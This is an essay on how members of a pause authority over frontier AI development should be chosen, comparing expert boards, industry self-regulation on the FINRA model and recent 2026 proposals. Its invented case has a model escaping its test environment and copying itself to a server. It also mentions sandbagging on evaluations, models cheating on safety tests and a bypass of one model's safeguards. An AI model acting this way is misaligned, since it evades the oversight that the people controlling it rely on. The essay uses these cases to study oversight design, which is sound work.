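# Who should sit on a body with the power to halt frontier AI development, and how its members should be chosen

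## What a pause authority is and what its members would decide

A pause authority is a body with the power to order one or more developers to stop training or releasing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies that develop these models are called laboratories, and well-known ones include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the second half of 2026, members of the US Congress and the governor of California proposed powers of this kind. Two of the laboratories had already asked for a way to slow the whole field.

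People who want a pause authority can still disagree about whether its members should be engineers, civil servants or ordinary citizens. Much of that disagreement arises because an order to halt involves several judgements of different kinds.

### The power to halt

Many people outside the laboratories test frontier models, advise on them or publish reports about them, but none of this gives them the power to halt development. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control over AI as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome. The ability to warn, audit, publish or recommend does not count as control by itself. A tester who discovers that a model can break into a bank's network, but can only report it, has no control in this sense.

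A pause authority could act at several stages. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an outside supervisor block the start of a training run above a stated amount of computing power, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) outside a sealed test environment. An authority could also order the withdrawal of a model already in use. If its members cannot reach a decision, a model that needs a licence stays off the market, while a model that only an emergency order can stop stays in use.

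A body may also have a power and not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had raised concerns for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but never the strongest. FINMA said afterwards that its toolkit also needed strengthening, so timidity may not fully explain what happened. Still, the case is a reason to care about who the members are as well as what the statute lets them do.

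### The parts of a halt decision

Members of a pause authority would have to estimate the danger of continuing development, judge how much danger is acceptable, weigh what would be lost by stopping, and decide when work may resume. They could agree on one of these questions and still disagree on another.

Suppose a laboratory is halfway through training a new model. Outside testers report that an unfinished version escaped its test environment in 4 of 200 trials and copied itself to a rented server. The pause authority has three days to decide whether to stop the training run.

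The authority's members need to know how likely the finished model is to cause a disaster, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals across a country. Estimating this takes technical skill, because somebody has to read the logs, work out whether the testers accidentally left the model a way out, and judge whether further training will make escapes more common. Two competent teams could study the same evidence and disagree, with one putting the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 50. Better tests might narrow that gap.

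Testing cannot settle whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster is acceptable. That depends on how bad the members think the disaster would be, and on whether it matters that the patients at risk never consented. Stopping also does harm, because the laboratory pays for idle computers, other patients wait longer for medicines the model might have helped to find, and a rival abroad gains several months. An economist can estimate some of these losses, but whether a country should give up part of its lead to spare its hospitals a small risk is a political choice, and many people will want somebody they can vote out to make it.

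A little arithmetic shows how the value judgements and the technical estimate interact. If a member thinks the disaster would be *H* times as bad as the halt, then halting is worthwhile on average when the chance of disaster is greater than 1/*H*. (This assumes that the halt removes the danger completely, which is generous.) Here is how three members with different values would vote:

| How many times worse the disaster is than the halt | Member halts if the chance exceeds | Vote if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | Vote if the chance is 1 in 50 |
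|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 20 | Continue | Continue |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | Continue | Halt |
| 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Halt | Halt |

Only the member who chose 100 needs to know which team is right. The other two would vote the same way whatever the engineers concluded, so for them the argument is only about values. Some people would also reject the calculation when the harm is permanent, because nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.

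If the members vote to halt, they must also decide what would end the halt. Engineers could propose a test, such as no escapes in 2,000 new trials. Even if the model passed, its true escape rate could be as high as about 1 in 670, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Whether that is good enough is another value judgement. So is whether the laboratory must show that the model is safe or the authority must show that it is dangerous. If the members want the halt to last until foreign rivals stop too, they are making foreign policy.

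Estimating a danger and deciding whether to accept it are overlapping tasks. Engineers have to choose which harms to count, and politicians have to understand the estimate to make a sensible decision. Still, the distinction explains much of the quarrel over membership. Someone who thinks the estimate is the hard part will want engineers as members, while someone more concerned with the difficulty of deciding what risk other people should bear will question engineers' right to decide it.

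### The calls of June 2026

Two laboratories asked for a way to slow down within a few days of each other, and neither settled who should operate it.

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic saw this trend pointing towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company did not think this was inevitable, but it warned that the rare faults of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. It argued that a slowdown or pause would give social institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) more time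 to keep up.

Anthropic argued that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who leads, and that a badly designed slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. That is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if such verification existed and other developers at or near the frontier did the same.

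The company added that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". In the invented case, the danger, the acceptable risk and the cost fall under the trigger, and the restart falls under the lifting condition. "Who adjudicates" is the membership question, which Anthropic left open. It wrote that people outside AI companies should be involved in the deliberation, but it was referring to conversations it planned to organise, not seats on a body with power over laboratories.

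OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, followed on 8 June with *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which called for an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to enable "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". That could describe either a forum where governments agree among themselves to slow down or a body that can give a laboratory an order. Only the latter is a pause authority. Altman and Pachocki named no members and proposed no way of choosing them, though they wrote that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, not only the companies building the most capable systems. The same memo listed an automated AI researcher, which would speed up development, among OpenAI's three main goals. In a later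 policy statement, OpenAI went slightly further, promising to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* pointed out that both companies expected to sell shares to the public within the year. The calls can still be sincere, since a company with shareholders to satisfy has reason to want a rule that binds its rivals equally. But it also has an interest in who applies the rule, so outsiders have reason to be wary of letting the laboratories choose those people.

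The demand soon spread beyond the two companies' leaders. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

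### Who can stop a laboratory today

The people who run a laboratory can stop its work whenever they like. Rosenbacke and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that, at most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. That access helps evaluators check the companies' work, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had yet described anyone outside the company who could halt it.

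Governments can exert more force, but only within their borders. In June, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable both for all its customers at a few hours' notice, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The US government also seems to have an informal say over releases. The MONITOR Act, now before Congress, would require approval before a laboratory could release an advanced model, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Neither example involves a standing body with published members and a defined power to stop training.

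Other US arrangements do not provide for a halt. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a summary of the state's main frontier AI law, lists duties to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report, with civil penalties for violations. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and some leading AI companies released in October 2026, is voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) treats it as a path towards self-regulation.

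Several proposals would go further. Three federal bills, MONITOR, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. A House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of 18 November would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of recursive self-improvement. Four outside experts, two of them former federal officials on science or AI policy, advised on the plan, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the power would belong to the state.

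The outcome under these plans still depends heavily on who decides, especially when the trigger is vague. As Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* observed in late November, California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgement rather than measurements.

### The candidates and the terms of independence

Six groups have a plausible claim to seats. Independent technical experts, meaning researchers and engineers with no current tie to a laboratory, can tell strong evidence of danger from weak. Industry representatives know the systems from the inside and can explain what would be lost in a halt. Former laboratory staff have much of the same knowledge and no longer draw a salary from a laboratory, though they may still have shares and friends there. Government officials have authority because they act under law and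 answer to elected leaders. Ethicists study which risks it is fair to impose on people, and for whose benefit. Members of the public have a claim that does not depend on expertise, because they would live with the result whether or not development was halted.

Any member could have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal tie that could sway their judgement. A member who owned shares in the laboratory in the invented case would lose money by voting to halt. The usual remedy is recusal, where the member withdraws from that decision. Recusal deals with ties that exist on the day of the vote, but does little about a member who hopes to work for the laboratory next year. A cooling-off period addresses this by barring people, for a set time, from moving between a regulated company and the body that oversees it.

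Pressure can also come from whoever appoints the members. For-cause protection means that a member can be removed only for stated reasons, such as misconduct or neglect of duty, and not for an unpopular vote. Staggered terms are fixed terms that end in different years, so no one can replace all the members at once. With both rules in place, a president who disliked a halt would have to wait for seats to fall vacant.

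Rosenbacke and colleagues judge independence by who can remove a member and who pays them, and they have drafted terms for a small body on that basis. It would have five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms, paid from a pooled fund, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. They reserve one seat each for AI safety research, public health or another field used to accountability, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No laboratory or fund being judged would get a seat. But this body would only judge whether laboratories had given adequate public answers about who controls their decisions. It could not stop a training run, and its members would never have to decide how much danger is acceptable.

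## The case for independent technical experts

The argument for filling a pause authority with independent technical experts is that its members would have to interpret technical evidence. In the invented case, the 4 escapes in 200 trials could overstate the risk if the testers accidentally made escape too easy, or understate it if the model detected the test and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. A member who cannot read the logs must take someone else's word for what happened, and that person will often work for the laboratory.

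The US government ran into this problem in June 2026, when it issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to shut off two models. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic had built those safeguards to keep users from reaching the hacking abilities of the underlying model, Mythos. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and the order followed within about a day, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The public could not use Fable 5 for 18 days.

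Rasser could not establish whether any third party had validated Amazon's claim, though Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that five other companies testing the release had also found a workaround. The officials may well have been right that the flaw existed, but they had no trusted process for judging how serious it was or whether a patch would have fixed it. The warning had also come privately from one of Anthropic's competitors.

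A minister with good advisers might have avoided this without giving them a vote. But a minister who cannot follow the evidence also cannot tell which adviser is right when they disagree, and can choose whichever answer is most convenient. With three days to decide, others have little time to object. If the experts hold the votes, a politician who dislikes their finding has to overrule them openly or change the law.

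### A board with binding votes

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what a voting board of experts might look like. The paper considers a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, and runs it as a single project. It focuses on how to make such a project less dangerous and takes no position on whether the government should take over.

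Congress would first pass an act giving the board power to permit or forbid the project's main steps. Civilians would lead it, because AGI would have uses far beyond the military. Its members would be technical experts with full votes and the same access to data centres, information and staff as the on-site contractors.

The project's engineers would then have to bring the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They would do this at several checkpoints:

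- before pre-training, the first main stage of training
- after pre-training, before the further training that adds safety features and improves particular skills
- before anyone in the project uses the model for research or other work
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The engineers would have to show that the model was safe or stop. Hastings-Woodhouse borrowed this requirement from industries such as nuclear power, where US regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. She doubted that anyone could write a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and concluded that pauses would probably be necessary, which means her board would routinely halt work.

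Emergencies would follow a faster route. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by going to a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model and so could not be influenced by it. The person who stopped the run might have to justify it to the project's internal monitors within an hour. If the monitors thought the threat credible, the board would hear of it within several more hours and make the final decision on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

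Hastings-Woodhouse tried to confine the board to technical safety. The board could stop a model, but other officials would decide whether to open talks with a rival country during the pause. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people measuring the danger would not also decide what to do about it.

### From one project to several companies

The checkpoints and safety cases would transfer easily to private training runs, which go through the same stages as government ones, but the board's access would not. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, July 2026) says that companies let outside testers in at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators the same access as employees, but a company can withdraw a promise, so a board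 with power over private laboratories would need a legal right of entry.

The board would also have to deal with competition between laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse saw a single set of thresholds as a key advantage of having only one project, because no domestic rival could race ahead under looser rules. If a board halts one of five laboratories, the other four may take its customers and its lead. The board would have to hold all five to the same standard, which means comparing models that their makers have tested in different ways.

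The workload would also grow. Hastings-Woodhouse expected her board to decide the key questions itself, because one frontier model would carry most of the risk. She contrasted the board with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners delegate much of their authority to a staff of nearly 3,000. If five laboratories each trained two frontier models a year, four checkpoints per model would mean 40 hearings a year, not counting emergencies. Members would depend on staff to read most of the evidence, which weakens the argument that voting members must be able to read it themselves.

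The largest change is legal, because a company can challenge a refusal in court, whereas a government can refuse its own project permission for almost any reason. *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis from 2025, identifies limits on agency rulemaking as the biggest obstacle to a US system of approvals for AI research. Rasser's proposal for a federal agency to review the security of frontier models from every major developer would put the burden of proof on the government. No restriction would last without an independently validated finding and a written decision, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

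That is nearly the reverse of Hastings-Woodhouse's rule. Suppose the experts in the invented case remain split, with some putting the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and others at 1 in 50. Under her rule, the laboratory has not made its case, so training stops. If Rasser's rule applied to training, the government would not have made its case, so the laboratory could continue. The same experts with the same evidence would produce opposite results, so people arguing over who sits on the board can easily miss that they disagree about who has the burden of proof.

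### The physicists of 1945

Hastings-Woodhouse based the argument for full votes partly on the history of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. Four physicists, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, formed a Scientific Panel that advised the committee but had no vote. Stimson's circle created the panel partly to calm scientists who were uneasy about using the bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014).

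At a meeting on 31 May, Lawrence suggested that demonstrating the bomb might persuade Japan to surrender. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the others worried that the bomb might fail, or that Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. By 1 June the committee had recommended using the bomb without warning. The panel gave its written advice only on 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Its members admitted that their fellow scientists disagreed, but wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee confirmed its decision on 21 June.

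Many of the project's scientists wanted something else. The *Franck Report* (1945), by a Chicago group led by James Franck, urged a demonstration on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. In July, Farrington Daniels polled 150 people at the Chicago laboratory. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported that only 15 per cent chose whatever use the military thought most effective, while 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 per cent wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers present. The question did not say what the military demonstration in Japan might hit. Leo Szilard and 69 co-signers addressed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) to Truman, but neither he nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

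Hastings-Woodhouse took this as a warning against token experts. The history only partly supports her. Three of the committee's full members, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, were scientists or engineers, so technical people did have votes. The four physicists on the panel also agreed with the committee, so giving them votes would probably have changed nothing. The scientists who lost the argument had not been chosen as advisers. Officials had chosen the project's leaders, who turned out to be closer to the officials' view than most of the scientists polled in Chicago were.

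The quarrel was only partly about physics. A physicist could estimate whether the bomb would explode, but predicting whether a demonstration would move the Japanese government required knowledge of Japanese politics. Compton and colleagues acknowledged that they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems. The Franck Report carried a similar disclaimer, but still gave advice about diplomacy at some length.

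The European Union has independent experts who can warn about AI models but cannot decide what to do about them. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to a Scientific Panel that helps it enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Panel members can issue a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk. The Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe. In the invented case, the decision had to be made within three days, so a response that took two weeks would have come too late. Speed is a better argument for giving experts a vote than the events of 1945, though a minister who had to answer an alert within a day would be nearly as fast.

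### Who counts as an expert

A board of experts needs a test of expertise, and AI has no agreed one. Hastings-Woodhouse warned against the obvious choice, a record of published research in machine learning (the branch of computer science behind today's AI), partly because of a survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew several ideas, on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows how many chose one of the bottom two steps for the AI safety ideas.

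| Idea | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How people can keep checking systems more capable than themselves | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
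| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

All respondents had at least some knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

These results support Hastings-Woodhouse's warning, but less firmly than she suggested. She wrote that most respondents had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, but the figures in the table also include people who had heard of an idea and knew nothing more. (Field's abstract has a similar slip, giving 21 per cent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, when that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) She also wrote that familiarity strongly predicted people's view of the risk, but the correlation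 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

The sample has weaknesses too. Nine in ten people did not reply, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. People can also recognise a danger without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, yet 51 per cent agreed with one of its main predictions, that advanced AI systems would develop drives to preserve themselves. Some of the 42 per cent who thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about may also have changed their minds since.

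How Congress defines an expert could settle some of the votes in advance. Survey respondents rated their agreement with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27. Congress will therefore tend to get members who are already worried if it asks for knowledge of the safety literature, and members who are less worried if it asks for a distinguished publication record.

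An appointing body might test candidates more fairly by giving them old safety cases with known faults and seeing who finds the faults. This would reward the skill the board needs, though it would not show who can foresee a kind of disaster that has never happened.

That work requires several skills that one person rarely has. An evaluation specialist, who tests what models can do, could judge whether the 4 escapes were genuine and whether the test drew out the model's full ability. A security specialist could judge what a copy of the model on a rented server might break into, and whether defenders could find and delete it. For biological dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse wanted tests of whether a model could guide an amateur through designing and releasing a weapon. A biologist could recognise instructions that would fail in a real laboratory, but would have no special skill at noticing that the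 model was deliberately underperforming.

Safety engineers study how whole systems fail. Suppose a company has two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100, and it claims that both will fail together only 1 time in 10,000. The claim is correct if the failures are independent. But if both safeguards rely on the same monitoring software, a single bug could defeat both, and the real figure might be close to 1 in 100. An excellent machine-learning researcher could miss this. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested recruiting people who have tested defence systems, alongside researchers from independent safety organisations and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models.

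The European Commission's panel of 60 is large enough to cover all these fields, and its members were chosen for experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. A board of five is too small to cover them in any depth. If it had one biologist, the other four members would be laypeople on biology and would probably defer to that colleague. Evaluation and safety engineering bear on every safety case, so experts in those fields have the best claim to permanent seats. Biologists could join for the cases that need them, or advise from the staff.

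California's governor used a broader definition of expertise to choose the four advisers on his shutdown plan. They were a former product leader at Google and Twitter, a professor who works on AI alignment, a former acting head of the White House science office, and a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). Those are good qualifications for designing an oversight system, but different ones are needed to read the logs after an AI system escapes.

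### Keeping experts to technical questions

Critics of an expert board worry that its members would pass off their own values as science. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would have a citizens' assembly decide the pace instead.

Defenders of the board can reply that the law could limit its remit. Elected politicians would decide how much danger is acceptable, and the experts would judge only whether a model exceeds that limit. Courts already divide decisions in roughly this way when a doctor testifies about an injury and a jury decides what compensation is fair.

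Hastings-Woodhouse's own design does not keep to that division. Her board both sets the acceptable level of risk and judges whether a model meets it. She drew on a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which distinguished assessing a risk from managing it and treated risk management as a matter of value judgements. She counted decisions to train or deploy a model as risk management, and gave the board a share in them. In a footnote she conceded that no clear line separates technical safety from strategy, since a member who fears losing to a rival country may tolerate more danger without noticing.

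Congress could repair part of this by setting the level of risk itself, for example by requiring a halt whenever the chance of disaster exceeded 1 in 100. In the invented case, the board would still have to combine estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 95, so training would have to stop. Their geometric mean, which is often used for numbers that differ by large factors, is about 1 in 224, so training could continue. Both methods have respectable defenders, and choosing between them means choosing how cautious to be.

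Better evidence would narrow the range of estimates and leave less room for such choices. But Nguyen and colleagues wrote that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that test results often come without a statement of their uncertainty. Until that changes, experts' values will affect their estimates, even if a limited remit keeps them out of diplomacy and industrial policy. Congress could require each member to publish an estimate and the method behind it, so that outsiders could at least see where a judgement about caution had influenced the result.

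## The case for giving the AI industry seats

A board of independent experts would still get much of its evidence from the laboratories it oversaw. Some people in and around the AI industry therefore want the industry to have seats. Their usual model is the self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its industry under government supervision. They most often cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms.

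### How FINRA divides its seats

As Thomas (2026) explained in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, a brokerage firm has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to trade securities. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules for its roughly 3,000 members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court.

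According to FINRA, its board has 22 governors, of whom 10 come from the industry, 11 represent the public, and one is FINRA's chief executive. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors.

Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, voting in groups by size. The board appoints the other three, and all the public governors, from candidates put forward by its nominating committee. Sitting industry governors therefore help choose the public governors who are meant to balance them. Governors serve three-year terms, and usually no more than two in a row.

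FINRA's board elections favour large firms. Its *Election Notice* (2026) reports 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones. Each group elects three governors, so a large firm's vote carries about 18 times as much weight as a small firm's. The industry has a minority of the board's seats, but according to FINRA (2026), the chair is Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James, whom the large firms re-elected as a governor in July.

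### Hassabis's standards body

The most prominent proposal to copy FINRA is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, which would make the body a pause authority over releases. The industry would probably provide most of the body's funding.

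Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the laboratories if the danger became serious enough. It is unclear whether a laboratory could refuse, as with the similar phrase in Altman and Pachocki's memo. This would matter in the invented case, because the model is only halfway through training and a review 30 days before release would come too late.

In the essay, Hassabis said only that the board would include leading independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and adapt. He gave more detail in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, describing a board with an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. Representatives of industry, government and open-source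 developers would sit alongside them. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

A month earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had also proposed a board of independent directors and industry representatives, but gave no numbers. Its plan for frontier models included no power to slow development, so Hassabis's proposal went further than his own company's.

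Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and two other technology executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, called it thoughtful, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, understood why the scheme might start as voluntary but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory.

### The White House plan

Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar. According to the story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Supporters hoped the plan would satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies frustrated by sudden interventions such as the Fable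 5 order. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. It was still unclear who would pay for the regulator and what tests it would run.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the leading AI companies. The order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The voluntary Joint Commitment came out in October, but no order setting up the regulator seems to have followed. By early December, a working body within the year, as Hassabis had hoped for, looked very unlikely.

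### What the industry would bring

People who build frontier models know things that outsiders cannot easily learn from documents. Thomas pointed out that details of training and safety testing are often trade secrets or unwritten know-how. In the invented case, a laboratory engineer might recognise the 4 escapes as a familiar fault in the test software. The engineer would also know that a laboratory can save a half-trained model and resume work later, so a short halt need not waste the training already done. An outsider might believe a company that claimed a short halt would waste it.

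Industry money would help hire such people. A second article by Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. At that rate, 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year, less than a sixth of FINRA's budget.

A self-regulatory organisation can also change its rules quickly. FINRA can put a minor change into effect as soon as it publishes the change, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A complete rewrite of a rule often takes a few months. An AI body with similar powers could replace a safety test soon after engineers discovered that models had learned to cheat on it, without waiting for Congress.

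Companies may obey rules more readily if they helped write them. They also have a competitive reason to want rules that bind everyone. If rivals agreed among themselves to slow down, they could break antitrust law, which forbids collusion. Congress can protect a self-regulatory organisation from antitrust liability, and Thomas noted that FINRA can already coordinate standards among rival firms without incurring it. This may be the best argument for using such an organisation to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

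Most of these benefits do not require the industry to have votes. In the design that Thomas published in July, technical staff would draft the rules with help from laboratory employees on loan, and the board would approve them and settle disputes. The board would therefore have engineers' knowledge even if no laboratory had a seat. Thomas would fund the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer had much leverage over the budget. A seat gives a company a say in the outcome, which may persuade it to accept the rules but also gives everyone else a reason to distrust them.

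### Public seats and industry money

FINRA's public majority is meant to deal with that distrust. The SEC required public seats on such boards after it emerged in 1994 that Nasdaq dealers had avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide.

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, warned that a public majority may not be enough. They worried about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. This could happen even if public members still formally held a majority of seats.

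FINRA's current board shows how public seats can go to people with industry backgrounds. Its 11 public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Three others are former securities regulators. Their experience is useful and they may all be scrupulous, but a rule against business relationships does not remove the outlook people acquire over a career in banking.

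The Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), a group of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, argued years ago in its *FINRA Governance Review* that public governors who think like the industry may provide only "a veneer of investor protection". It also criticised the nominating committee, where public governors may only equal industry governors in number, so that one public governor who sides with the industry can decide who gets nominated. The dispute was already old at the time, as InvestmentNews' *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors* (2017) pointed out.

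Some evidence suggests that FINRA is lenient, though it is hard to say whether the board is the cause. Kahn reported that in the first year FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label, but it advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault. FINMA, a public regulator, was also reluctant to use its strongest power against Credit Suisse, so industry seats may not be the whole explanation.

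Nguyen and colleagues thought that changing the board would not solve the problem by itself. They compared industry funding to the system in which companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Their remedy was to separate three jobs:

- Non-industry money would pay for the standards that define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
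- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the tests.

The companies would also sign multi-year agreements to provide money and access to their models, so that a laboratory could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The proposal included reserved seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments as well.

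Even a board with no industry members could apply a definition of "safe" that the industry had paid somebody to write. The rule on standards addresses this problem, which the allocation of seats cannot solve. But the proposal does not specify a source for the neutral money, and Thomas considered congressional funding too unstable. His charge on computing power is a possible compromise, since companies could not withhold it, though it would still be industry money.

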